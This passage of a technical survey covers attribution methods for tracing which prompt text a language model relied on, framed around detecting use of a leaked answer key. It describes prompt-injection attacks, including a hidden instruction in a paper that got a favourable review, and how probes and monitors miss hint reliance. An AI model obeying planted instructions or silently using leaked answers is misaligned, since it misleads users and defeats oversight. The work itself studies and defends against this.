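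In the verb test, attention flow's correlation with the replacement results was 0.70 in the final layer, about the same as rollout's. It did better than rollout in the middle layers and when both were compared with gradients. But its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so a prompt twice as long takes about 16 times as long to process. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left it out of its experiments for this reason. Attention flow also ignores what the heads copy, and would still give the passage 0.4 if the head copied nothing.

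### Counting what the heads copy

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, use the vectors that heads copy as well as the attention weights. This allows for the short vectors often found at sinks and punctuation. They treat a run as a graph in which each node is the vector at one position and layer, and each edge is one of the contributions that add up to it. If a vector $y$ is the sum of $z_1, \dots, z_m$, the importance of $z_j$ depends on how close it is to $y$:

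$$\text{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\max\left(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y\rVert_1,\ 0\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_k - y\rVert_1,\ 0\right)}$$

The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The measure comes from ALTI, an earlier method introduced in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022). A vector of zeros gets an importance of zero, so the empty copy in the two-layer case would not count.

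The algorithm finds the routes behind an output by starting from the last vector at the answer position. It keeps the edges whose importance exceeds a threshold, follows them down to earlier vectors, and repeats. It needs only one run of the model and took 5 seconds for a batch of 50 examples, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search that replaced internal signals one by one.

A copied vector can be irrelevant to the answer, and its edge will still have a positive importance. For example, the vector might carry only the information that a tag is present, not which letter is inside. The scores also don't depend on which output token the investigator wants to explain, so the metadata gets the same score for answer C as for answer A.

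Ferrando and Voita compared their routes with earlier findings about GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Other researchers had used patching, which replaces internal signals with those from another prompt, to identify the heads responsible. The new routes consisted largely of the same heads, but they also included several others that appeared for almost every prompt. These additional heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita compared the results with those from prompts that contained three different names.

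The choice of comparison prompt affected which heads were important. In another task, the model had to complete a sentence about something that lasted from one year to a later one. Changing the first year to one ending in 01 left the important heads almost unchanged, presumably because the model still had to find a larger number. When the first year ended in 00 instead, the heads that other researchers had linked to finding a larger number became less important.

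Routes from a prompt with a leaked answer would probably include generic heads too. To find the part specific to the leaked letter, an investigator would have to compare those routes with routes from a prompt that leaks a different letter.

### Passing credit back from the answer

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the model's output score among the inputs, starting from the output and working one layer at a time. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the method's conservation principle, that the shares in every layer add up to the original score. If a layer computes $2a + 3b$ with $a = 4$ and $b = 1$, the output is 11, of which $a$ gets 8 and $b$ gets 3. Setting $a$ to zero would also lower the output by 8, so in a linear model the method agrees with leave-one-out.

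Credit is harder to divide in attention because attention multiplies a weight by a value, and both depend on the text. A variant called CP-LRP treats the weights as fixed and passes all the credit to the values. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) instead sends half the credit to the attention weights, and from there through the softmax to the queries and keys. According to the paper, this takes about as much computation as a single backward pass, the step that calculates gradients during training.

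If leaked metadata makes a later head attend to option C in the question, CP-LRP would credit only the text of option C for this step. AttnLRP can also credit the metadata, because it traces what determined where the head attended.

Under the equal split, scores can depend on the order of the calculation, even when that order has no effect on what the model does. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the computer multiplies 2 by 3 first, the final step gives 12 to the 4 and 12 to the product of 2 and 3, which is then split into 6 for each. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 gets 12, and the 3 and 4 get 6 each. The product is 24 either way, and setting any of the numbers to zero would lower it by 24.

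UNPACK, from *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, May 2026), also traces credit back from the output token. It divides the credit at each attention head equally among the value, query and key, then passes each share to the earlier components that produced it. Each step is labeled, so the result can show that a name's information entered a particular head through its value input. Scores can be negative when a token made the output less likely.

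Chen and colleagues checked UNPACK against the known mechanism for the "Mary and John" task, in which other researchers had used patching to establish three connections between groups of heads. For each connection, UNPACK found the expected group in at least 95% of its traces, with a median rank of 3 or better. In a separate test on models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, scores for how strongly components interact also predicted the damage from cutting those components off from later layers. The rank correlations within each layer were between 0.72 and 0.96.

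Components in layer 0, the earliest layer, received high credit on every prompt, whether or not the prompt contained a repeated name. When Chen and colleagues used prompts with no repeated name, the heads that patching had identified in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the relevant inputs 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while the layer 0 components barely changed. Chen and colleagues suggest that layer 0 acts like a bias term, adding much the same thing to every computation.

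They conclude that UNPACK measures how much a component contributed in the run that took place, and that a large contribution doesn't mean the component was necessary. They needed a matched prompt to tell which contributing components were necessary, and had no suitable one for the task about years. They write that contribution "complements intervention rather than replacing it". If UNPACK gave leaked metadata a high score, an investigator would still need a second prompt to find out whether the leaked letter mattered.

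Methods can also disagree about the same token. In the "Mary and John" task, Chen and colleagues measured how much credit the second "John" received for making "John" a more likely continuation than "Mary". Its share of all the positive credit was 2.1% under AttnLRP, 7.3% under UNPACK and 26.2% under CP-LRP. They point out that nobody knows the correct figure. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a study of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that every method makes assumptions, and that most scores measure causal effects only under further assumptions that researchers rarely state.

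### Insertion and deletion curves

Researchers have no correct scores to compare with, so they usually test whether a method ranks tokens in a useful order. In a deletion test, they remove the highest-ranked tokens first and plot the probability of the original response after each step. A good ranking makes the probability fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. An insertion test starts with the tokens removed and restores the highest-ranked ones first, so a larger area is better. Another version removes tokens once from most to least relevant and once in the reverse order, then measures the gap between the two curves.

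Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, ran insertion and deletion tests on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text. They introduced their own method, VTRACE, and compared it with seven others. These are averages over their six sets of visual reasoning questions, with image and text tokens ranked together:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
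|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Information flow routes | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| AttnLRP | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| VTRACE | 0.61 | 0.18 |

Rollout was close to the newer methods on insertion but clearly worse on deletion. When Yuan and colleagues ranked only the image tokens, rollout beat information flow routes and AttnLRP on insertion for two of the six sets.

You et al. found a much larger difference when they tested BERT on sentiment in short sentences (SST) and film reviews (IMDB). They measured the gap between the two removal curves and how well each method's scores correlated with leave-one-out.

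| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Gap, SST | Gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

Rollout's scores had almost no relationship to the effect of removing a single word. More surprisingly, AttnLRP did better than leave-one-out on the curves, although its scores correlated only weakly with leave-one-out's. This is possible because the curves measure the effect of removing many words in sequence. When a film review repeats its verdict, leave-one-out underrates the repetitions, and a method that ranks them all highly will produce a steeper curve. AttnLRP's scores may therefore be right where they differ from leave-one-out's, but its success on the curves doesn't show that it can predict the effect of deleting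 one passage.

A curve can also be insensitive to a particular passage's rank. Suppose the response includes a page of reasoning about a question, and removing the question makes that reasoning almost impossible. Any method that ranks the question first will produce a curve that drops to nearly zero immediately. The curve will be nearly the same whether the method ranks the leaked metadata second or last.

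The curves also don't test whether a method can show which answer a passage favoured. Chen and colleagues measured the gap between the two removal curves for GPT-2 Small on 300 ordinary sentences. UNPACK scored 0.085 and information flow routes 0.084, ahead of AttnLRP at 0.066 and CP-LRP at 0.049. Information flow routes nearly matched the best result even though its scores are the same for every possible output token.

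Some versions of the test have a more basic flaw. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examined one in which a token's score sets the chance that it stays in the prompt. A method that gives higher scores overall keeps more words, which helps the model reproduce its original output. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept about 80 words on average and got 0.132 on a measure of whether the retained words were sufficient. The six established methods compared on this measure kept 8 to 21 words on average, and none scored above 0.089.

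When Huang and Chan made every method keep the same expected number of words, random scores came last on average, as they should. No method was clearly best at picking out sufficient words, and most beat random scores only when at least half the words remained. Their tests did not include rollout, but the results are a reason for caution about small differences on such measures, especially when a leaked answer is only a few tokens long.

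### Chaining scores through the written reasoning

All of these methods can score both the prompt and the text the model has already written. When a model reasons before answering, they may give much of the credit for the answer to the last few sentences it wrote. Metadata that shaped an earlier step could then get a low score because its influence passed through the reasoning.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this with a method called CAGE. It builds a graph of sentences or tokens, unlike the graphs of internal features that other researchers built for Claude 3.5 Haiku. An existing attribution method first scores how much each sentence in the prompt and the earlier reasoning influenced each new sentence. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each new sentence add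 up to 1. It then adds up all the paths:

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

$A$ contains the direct influences and $Y$ the total ones. Suppose the answer gets 0.1 of its influence from the metadata, 0.2 from the question and 0.7 from one sentence of reasoning, and that sentence gets 0.6 from the metadata and 0.4 from the question. The metadata's total influence on the answer is then 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.52, and the question's is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.48. The metadata has slightly more total influence than the question, though only half as much direct influence.

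Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they inserted irrelevant sentences into math problems and measured the proportion of original sentences that received a roughly equal share of the credit. When the scores came from replacing one sentence at a time, CAGE raised this proportion from 0.26 to 0.44 for Llama 3 8B. It improved the result in 17 of 20 combinations of model and scoring method. The test assumes that the model used all the original sentences about equally, which nobody had established.

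CAGE also had the best score on every deletion test that Walker and Ewetz ran. On questions that required several facts, for example, it reduced the area under the curve for Qwen 3 8B from 0.305 to 0.230. VTRACE follows paths through the reasoning in a similar way, and without that step its average insertion score fell from 0.61 to 0.47. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the relevant part of a picture, an officer's cap, ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct influence, 51st along the strongest path and 2nd when the method added up every path.

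These results are good evidence that direct scores miss some of a passage's influence, but chaining the scores also has problems. CAGE rescales every set of influences to add up to 1, which discards their absolute size. If removing the metadata lowered the log-probability of a sentence by 0.002 and removing the question lowered it by 0.001, the metadata would get two thirds of the credit, the same as for drops of 2 and 1. If a model answered almost entirely from memory, CAGE would still divide all the credit among the passages in the prompt.

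Multiplying the scores can also join unrelated influences. The metadata might affect how confidently the model words a step, while the answer depends on a number in that step that came from the question. CAGE would give the metadata a positive score because both links are real, even if changing the leaked letter never changed the answer. Rollout also gives a passage a positive score when a head attends to it but copies nothing useful from it. Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as an abstraction for tracing influence rather than a direct account of the model's internal computation. To check a particular chain, an investigator would have to change the leaked letter and let the model write its reasoning again.

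## Predicting reliance from a single run

Removing a passage and running the model again tests reliance directly, but it multiplies the computation needed for each answer checked. An operator with 100,000 recorded answers, each from a prompt with dozens of passages, may first want to know which few to examine further. Several methods therefore use the internal values of the recorded run to estimate what deleting a passage would have shown. Some use attention weights and others use the residual stream. The better ones are trained on runs where the deletion was actually carried out.

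### Learning how much each head counts

An average of attention weights treats every head alike. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* introduced AT2, a method that gives each head its own coefficient. Cohen-Wang and colleagues illustrate the reason with a question about a kicker's shortest field goal in an American football game. While Phi-3.5-mini wrote a sentence listing the kicker's three field goal distances, one head in layer 19 attended strongly to those numbers in the match report, but two other heads attended to seemingly unrelated words.

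To score a passage $s$, AT2 adds up the attention that each head gives to the passage's tokens and averages over the tokens of the response $Y$. It then multiplies each head's figure by that head's coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ and adds up the results over all layers $\ell$ and heads $h$:

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{\ell h} \cdot \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{i \in Y}\sum_{j \in s} a_{ij}^{(\ell h)}$$

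Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so AT2 learns 1,024 coefficients for it, one per head. Suppose a model had only two heads, with coefficients 4 and 0.1. If the metadata gets 0.10 of the first head's attention and 0.05 of the second's, its score is 4 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.405. If a sentence in the question gets 0.02 and 0.40, its score is 4 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.12. AT2 therefore ranks the metadata first, whereas averaging attention across the two heads would rank the question sentence first, at 0.21 against 0.075.

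The coefficients come from ablations. Training repeats four steps:

1. Take a prompt and the model's response, and hide each token of the context with probability one half, by stopping every head from attending to it.
2. Measure the probability of the same response and convert it to log-odds.
3. Add up the AT2 scores of the tokens that remain, which gives a prediction.
4. Adjust the coefficients so that the predictions correlate as closely as possible with the measured log-odds.

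Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, which takes about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes. After that, a new response needs no ablations.

The scores were evaluated on two measures. The top-k drop is the fall in the response's log-probability after removing the $k$ highest-scoring passages, with $k = 5$. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual probabilities across many random deletions. On both measures, AT2 beat averaged attention for Llama-3.1-8B and for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did quite poorly. AT2 performed about as well as ContextCite, which needs many ablations for each example. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions did nearly as well as those learned from the task itself.

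AT2 is much better evidence than an attention heat map, but only because its scores have been checked against ablations. The scores predict how the model's output would change if a passage were deleted. Like the deletion test itself, they can therefore miss a leaked answer that the model copied but would have worked out anyway. Training on many such cases would reduce the weight AT2 gives to the attention through which the model copied the answer.

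AT2 is also trained to predict the full effect of hiding a token, including any influence that travels through relay tokens, but its score uses only direct attention from the response to the passage. If a passage's content reaches the response through a separator, AT2 can be right only if direct attention happens to rise and fall with that indirect influence. The same problem can arise when a passage influences the response through the model's written reasoning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, with the model's own thoughts among the sources, and they note that a final response is often a condensed version of those thoughts.

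A given score, such as 0.4, does not correspond to any particular drop in probability, because doubling every coefficient would leave the correlations in training unchanged. Both quality measures test whether the method ranks passages well within a prompt, not whether the top score is low when the model used none of them.

### Heads that copy from the prompt

Researchers can also look for heads that perform a recognisable function, instead of fitting a coefficient to every head. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, searched for heads that copy text from the prompt into the answer. They hid a sentence, such as a tip about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park, inside a long unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence could answer. A token counted towards a head's retrieval score if the head attended most to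 that same token in the hidden sentence as the model wrote it. A head that did this for 9 of 10 tokens had a score of 0.9.

Wu and colleagues averaged each head's scores over about 600 tests per model and called any head with an average above 0.1 a retrieval head. About 3 to 6% of heads qualified, and roughly half or more scored exactly zero.

Switching heads off adds causal evidence to the attention evidence so far. When Wu and colleagues masked the 50 highest-scoring heads, every model's performance on the hidden-sentence test fell below 50%, while masking 50 random heads did much less damage. In *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) found that masking the 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2-7B cut its recall of a hidden code from 100% to zero, while masking 87 random heads had no effect.

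An investigator might therefore check whether the retrieval heads attended to a leaked answer, and some results support this approach. When a model failed to find the hidden sentence and made something up, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, the usual attention sink. Masking the retrieval heads also made little difference when Mistral-7B answered exam questions without written reasoning, presumably because those answers came from memory.

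But masking shows that the model needs these heads to find hidden sentences in general, not that the answer in a particular run depended on whatever the heads attended to. Masking them also badly hurt Mistral-7B's written reasoning, which requires attending to the question and earlier steps, so the heads are also active when the model reasons without using a leak. The copying criterion is also ambiguous when the answer is a single letter. The "C" in the metadata and the "C" that labels an option can be the same token, so a head that attends to the option's label would look like a copying head even if it didn't attend to the leak.

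In *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured attention to a whole relevant passage instead. They gave Llama-3.2-3B questions that each came with 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. They ranked the model's 672 heads by how much attention each gave to that document while the model wrote its response, and called the top ones contextual heads. When they increased the top 20 heads' attention weights on the relevant document, accuracy rose from 59% to as much as 91.6%. Decreasing those weights lowered accuracy to 32.0%, not far above the 27.6% the model reached without the document. Increasing the attention of up to 20 random heads improved accuracy by less than 0.3%.

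The attention of these heads also differed between correct and wrong answers. Among questions that the model could answer with the relevant document alone, the top head gave that document 0.29 of its attention when the model answered correctly given all 20 documents, and 0.11 when it answered wrongly. A well-chosen head can thus distinguish outcomes that an average over all heads might not. But the figure for correct answers is an average, and it includes some answers that the model could have given from memory.

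### Why a head's label may not transfer

Different methods of finding retrieval heads select different heads. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, argue that scoring heads by strict copying misses those that find relevant material by its meaning. They scored each head of Llama-3.1-8B by the attention from a question's words to the documents that answer it, using 70 examples from a test of long-term memory in chat assistants. Only 8 of their top 32 heads were also in the top 32 by the copying score. Masking their heads almost destroyed the model's ability to find a hidden sentence. Masking the copying heads did much less harm, even though the copying score comes from that task.

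Bayram found a similar disagreement between two closely related detectors. One used attention at the position where the answer begins, and the other used attention from the answer's own tokens. The detectors agreed on 22% of the heads that either selected in Qwen2.5-7B, and on 47% in OLMo-2-7B. The claim that "the retrieval heads attended to the leaked answer" may therefore be true under one definition of a retrieval head and false under another.

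Even a head with an agreed label may do something else on other text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from Anthropic for viewing a head's behaviour over a broad sample of text, and uses it on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Earlier work had identified a head that helps the model track the width of a line. On the broad sample, the same head also connected the pieces of long words and the two tokens that make up a year such as 1776. It attended strongly for years from 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones, which the researchers found only by trying every year.

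Earlier work found that another head helps Claude 3.5 Haiku answer multiple-choice questions by attending to the option that the model has internally marked as correct and copying its letter. But none of the examples that activated the head most were multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues now think that it helps the model repeat whatever content it has marked as relevant, for example in a dialogue, though they aren't sure that this covers everything it does. Even on an exam question, its attention to option C would show only that the model had marked C as correct, and the mark could have come from a leaked answer in the metadata or from the model's own knowledge.

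A third head gives an example of a relay token. In a text about a trip to Zambia, at the word "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", the head put 0.87 of its attention on an unrelated "a". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written information about Zambia at that position. When the researchers changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention dropped to 0.08. The connection could not have been explained from the text alone.

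This also matters for AT2, because each coefficient summarises how useful a head's attention was for predicting reliance in the training examples. If the head functions differently on an unfamiliar kind of prompt, the coefficient will give its attention the wrong weight.

### Tracing planted passages

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) presents an attention method for operators to use after an attacker has slipped instructions or false statements into a model's context and obtained the output they wanted. The method is meant to find the text responsible for that output. It starts from averaged attention and makes two changes.

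The first change is to average over only the five most attended tokens in each passage. Attention within a passage tends to concentrate on a few tokens, often full stops, where the researchers suspect the model gathers information about the whole sentence. Averaging over all 100 words would dilute that signal.

The other change deals with duplicates. If several passages push the model towards the same output, they compete for attention and each gets a smaller share. Wang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the largest attention weight that any of $m$ such tokens can receive:

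$$\alpha_{\max} \le \frac{1}{1 + (m-1)\,e^{-\delta}}$$

Here $\delta$ grows with the length of the query vector and with how much the tokens' keys differ. When the keys are identical, $\delta$ is zero and the limit is $1/m$, so five tokens with identical keys can each get at most a fifth of the head's attention. AttnTrace therefore draws 30 random samples of the context, each with 40% of the passages, computes the scores in each sample and averages them. If five of 50 passages are planted, a typical sample contains two of them, and each can get more attention than when all five are present.

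HotpotQA questions require facts from several documents. The context for each question consisted of 50 retrieved passages, with five planted to support a false answer. For MuSiQue, the researchers reused the test developed for TracLLM, with five copies of a planted instruction. Each method selected five passages, and the table shows the share of those that were planted, for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | MuSiQue, planted instructions | HotpotQA, planted falsehoods | Seconds per HotpotQA case |
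|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.80 | 135.3 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.95 | 8.1 |

On HotpotQA, AttnTrace also found 95% of the planted passages, compared with 80% for TracLLM. AT2's learned coefficients helped with the planted instructions but did worse than a plain average on the planted falsehoods. Wang and colleagues suggest that competition between passages was one reason, and that the important heads may differ between tasks, as the work on retrieval heads would predict.

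AttnTrace is only partly a single-run method, because it feeds the recorded response back to the model 30 times with random parts of the context missing and measures the attention each time. A planted copy that the model ignored in the original run, because it attended to another copy, can score highly in a sample where the other copy is absent. This helps with cleaning up after an attack, since every copy is dangerous, but makes the scores less useful for establishing which copy the model used. The precision figures don't show this either, because they count every planted passage as a correct find whether or not it contributed to the output.

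### A known culprit and an open question

AttnTrace performs well on a task that is easier than investigating a suspected leak. In the experiments, the model gave the output the attacker wanted, so some passage was almost certainly responsible and AttnTrace only had to rank the candidates. It always named five. When the researchers planted three passages instead, it still found 99% of them on a set of questions from web searches, but its precision was 0.59 because at least two of the five it named had to be harmless. With no planted passages, all five would be harmless, and an investigator couldn't tell that from the ranking.

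Wang and colleagues used a separate detector, DataSentinel, to check the three top-ranked passages for injected instructions. On full-length documents, DataSentinel raised an alarm every time, even when the document was clean. On the three passages alone, it raised false alarms for 6% of clean documents and missed 0% to 21% of attacks, depending on their type. But DataSentinel detects text that looks like an attack. A corresponding detector for a leaked answer key would show only that the key was present, which is already known.

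A deletion test in the same study provides stronger evidence. Removing the five passages that AttnTrace had named reduced the attack's success rate on MuSiQue from 77% to 1%, which shows that at least some of the removed text had been driving the output.

The distinction matters more when the model is closed. Wang and colleagues could not see the attention of GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Haiku and several other models, so they ran each prompt and output through Llama-3.1-8B and used its attention instead. The results were almost as good as for Llama's own outputs. With three planted instructions on MuSiQue, AttnTrace found 92% of them for GPT-5 and 93% for Llama-3.1-8B.

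This success is a reason to doubt the trace as evidence of what GPT-5 did. The attention weights describe how Llama-3.1-8B processes a text that already includes the answer, and for the same text they would be the same however GPT-5 had arrived at that answer. Suppose leaked metadata gave the answer as C, and GPT-5 ignored it but reached C by solving the question itself. Llama-3.1-8B might well still attend to the metadata's C when processing the answer, because the two match. The trace would identify text that supports the answer, but it couldn't show whether that text influenced GPT-5. Here too, the evidence about GPT-5 itself came from deletion, which reduced the attack's success rate on GPT-5 from 60% to zero.

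The researchers also applied the method to a scientific paper with a hidden instruction to write a positive review. GPT-4o-mini reviewed the paper favourably. A trace with Llama-3.1-8B covered more than 18,000 words in 36 seconds and ranked the 100-word segment containing the instruction first. The trace helps a reader who knows about the instruction find it quickly, but a deletion test on GPT-4o-mini is still needed to determine whether the instruction changed the review.

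### Probes trained on paired runs

Attention weights show which positions each head attends to, while a probe on the residual stream can use what the model has computed from the information those heads copied. Researchers can compare paired runs with and without a hint to label whether the model relied on it, then train a probe to predict that label from the hinted run alone.

Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to separate motivated answers from merely aligned ones, again using only reasoning that didn't mention the hint. At the end of the reasoning, the probes outperformed GPT-5 nano, which had the full text. Probes that used only the model's internal state before it began writing predicted whether it would switch to the hinted answer about as well as GPT-5 nano did with the full text. The hinted letter was easy to recover at the start of the reasoning, nearly impossible in the middle,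 and possible again near the end. A probe applied only in the middle could therefore miss a hint that later affected the answer.

Ferreira and colleagues tested how well such probes carry over to unfamiliar data. Their models all had 1 billion parameters. Some of the original models hardly followed hints, so the researchers first trained them to follow hints. They measured success with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen run with reliance scores higher than a randomly chosen run without it, where guessing gives 0.5. They trained the probes on one set of mathematics problems and one set of common-sense questions, then tested them on different sets of each kind. Brackets show the change from the score on the familiar test set.

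| How the model reasons | New mathematics problems | New everyday questions |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.90 (−0.01) | 0.88 (−0.06) |
| In writing | 0.91 (0.00) | 0.76 (−0.05) |
| In internal vectors (CODI) | 0.87 (−0.03) | 0.74 (−0.17) |
| In internal vectors, trained step by step (SIM-CoT) | 0.85 (−0.05) | 0.53 (−0.25) |

The probes transferred well in mathematics, but on everyday questions the performance of one of them fell almost to chance. Someone using that probe could not have predicted the drop from its results on familiar questions.

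In mathematics, the written reasoning was nearly as informative as the model's internal state. A language model trained to judge the text reached 0.89 on the new problems, against 0.91 for the probe. The model's answer contradicted the last step of its own calculation 79% of the time when it relied on the hint and 4% of the time when it did not. On the common-sense questions, the equivalent sign was an answer that the reasoning never mentioned. This appeared in 26% of runs where the model relied on the hint and 7% of the others. On these questions, the model could write plausible support for whatever the hint suggested.

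As with METR's detector, these results may partly reflect the difficulty of the questions. After its training to follow hints, the model that reasons in writing answered 59.5% of the mathematics problems correctly without a hint and 98.6% with one, so it relied on the hint for nearly every problem it couldn't solve alone. A probe that detected only hard problems could therefore score well, but it would wrongly report reliance when a model guessed at a hard question and happened to pick the leaked option.

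### When the signal does not reach the explanation

Denamganaï (2026) tested for a shortcut of this kind in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, using Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter and no written reasoning. Whenever a hint made a model switch to the hinted option, Denamganaï built a control prompt in which the same kind of hint pointed to the answer the model had given without one. Both transcripts show a hint followed by a matching answer, so telling them apart requires the run without a hint.

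The activation came from just before the model wrote its answer letter. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, separated the two cases with an AUROC of 0.73 for Qwen and 0.87 for Gemma on MMLU. On WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge, the figures were 0.72 and 0.76.

A rule that calls the hint decisive whenever the hinted option is wrong needs no information about the model, yet it scored 0.82 on Qwen's MMLU prompts, better than the probe. It works because the control hints point to the model's own answer, which is usually right, while nearly all the hints that cause a switch point to wrong options. Denamganaï therefore also tested the probe on questions where the model's own answer and the hinted one were both wrong, so the rule could not separate the two cases. The probe scored 0.84, although the sample was so small that the true figure could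 lie between about 0.67 and 0.96. This is reasonable evidence that Qwen's activation contained information about the hint's effect and not just about the correct answer.

A probe's score is hard to interpret. A natural language autoencoder tries to express the same information in words, using two models. One writes an English description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

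None of the 465 descriptions of Qwen's activations or the 630 of Gemma's mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and the fact that the model was about to answer. When judges had only these descriptions, they were barely better at deciding whether the hint had caused the answer than when they had descriptions from other prompts. Two other methods of turning activations into text did no better.

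Denamganaï explains why accurate reconstruction can't guarantee a truthful description. If someone swapped words in every description according to a fixed code, and taught the second model to undo the swap, the rebuilt activations would be exactly as good, but the descriptions would mislead a human reader. The training also doesn't require a description to rule out a similar but false account, such as that the model ignored the hint.

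The test covered one position in the text, and a description from another position might have mentioned the hint. Still, a description can omit the leaked answer even when the activation behind it contains signs that the model used that answer, so the omission is no evidence that the model didn't use it.

### How many false alarms an accusation can tolerate

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks runs, but an accusation needs a threshold. A false positive is a run that scores above the threshold although removing the passage would not have changed the answer. If the scores of runs with and without reliance follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC determines how much reliance a detector can catch at each rate of false positives:

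| AUROC | Caught at 5% false positives | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 (Qwen, MMLU) | 22% | 7% | 1% |
| 0.87 (Gemma, MMLU) | 48% | 23% | 7% |
| 0.91 (written reasoning, new mathematics problems) | 60% | 33% | 12% |

Real scores needn't follow such curves, but the table gives a sense of scale. Whether 1% is low enough depends on how common reliance is. Let $\pi$ be the share of runs with reliance, $t$ the share of those that the detector catches and $f$ the false-positive rate. The share of accusations that are correct is

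$$P = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose a model relies on a leaked answer in 2% of 100,000 runs. With the best detector in the table and a false-positive rate of 1%, the operator would flag about 670 of the 2,000 runs with reliance and 980 of the other 98,000, so only 41% of the flags would be correct. For 95% of them to be correct while the detector still caught a third of the cases, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 2,800. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the detector would need an AUROC of about 0.98.

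The requirement is easier to meet when other evidence already suggests reliance. If that evidence made reliance as likely as not, a false-positive rate of 1.8% would be enough for the same confidence.

A rate of 1 in 2,800 is also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that the true rate is that low, a tester would need to see no false alarms in about 8,400 independent runs where the model did not rely on the passage. Denamganaï's test on Qwen used only 388 prompts, built from 77 questions.

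Such a test must include runs in which the leaked answer was present, the model's answer matched it, and the model would have given that answer anyway. Runs with no leak in the prompt, or with an answer that contradicts the leak, are easy for a detector to clear. The 6% rate for DataSentinel comes from documents with nothing planted in them, so it doesn't show how often the method would wrongly report that a model used a passage that was present but made no difference.

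A threshold chosen on one set of questions may also fail on another. Denamganaï notes that comparing accounts within one conversation shows whether the information is present, but a monitor in use needs one threshold for all conversations, and some conversations may produce higher scores overall. As with deletion tests, scoring every passage in a prompt also increases the number of errors. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an average of two out of 200 unused passages would be wrongly flagged as used.

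None of the detectors described here has a demonstrated false-positive rate low enough to support an accusation by itself, but they could save a lot of work. In the example with 100,000 runs, the operator could remove the leaked answer, repeat only the 1,650 flagged runs, and drop any accusation the repeat run didn't support. About 1,330 runs in which the model relied on the answer would be left unchecked.

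## Blocking attention and patching internal paths

The detectors in the last section only estimate what would happen without a passage. A researcher who has the model's weights can also intervene during the run, leaving the leaked answer in the prompt but blocking chosen parts of the model from attending to it, then checking whether the model's answer changes. The researcher can also replace the activations on one internal path with those that a different leaked letter would have produced. These experiments give causal evidence, but what a result shows depends on exactly what was blocked or replaced and how the rest of the model responded.

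### Attention knockout

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced the blocking method, which they call attention knockout. It extends something that text-generating transformers already do. To stop a position from reading later tokens, the model adds minus infinity to those tokens' scores before the softmax. Attention knockout does the same to earlier tokens that the researcher chooses:

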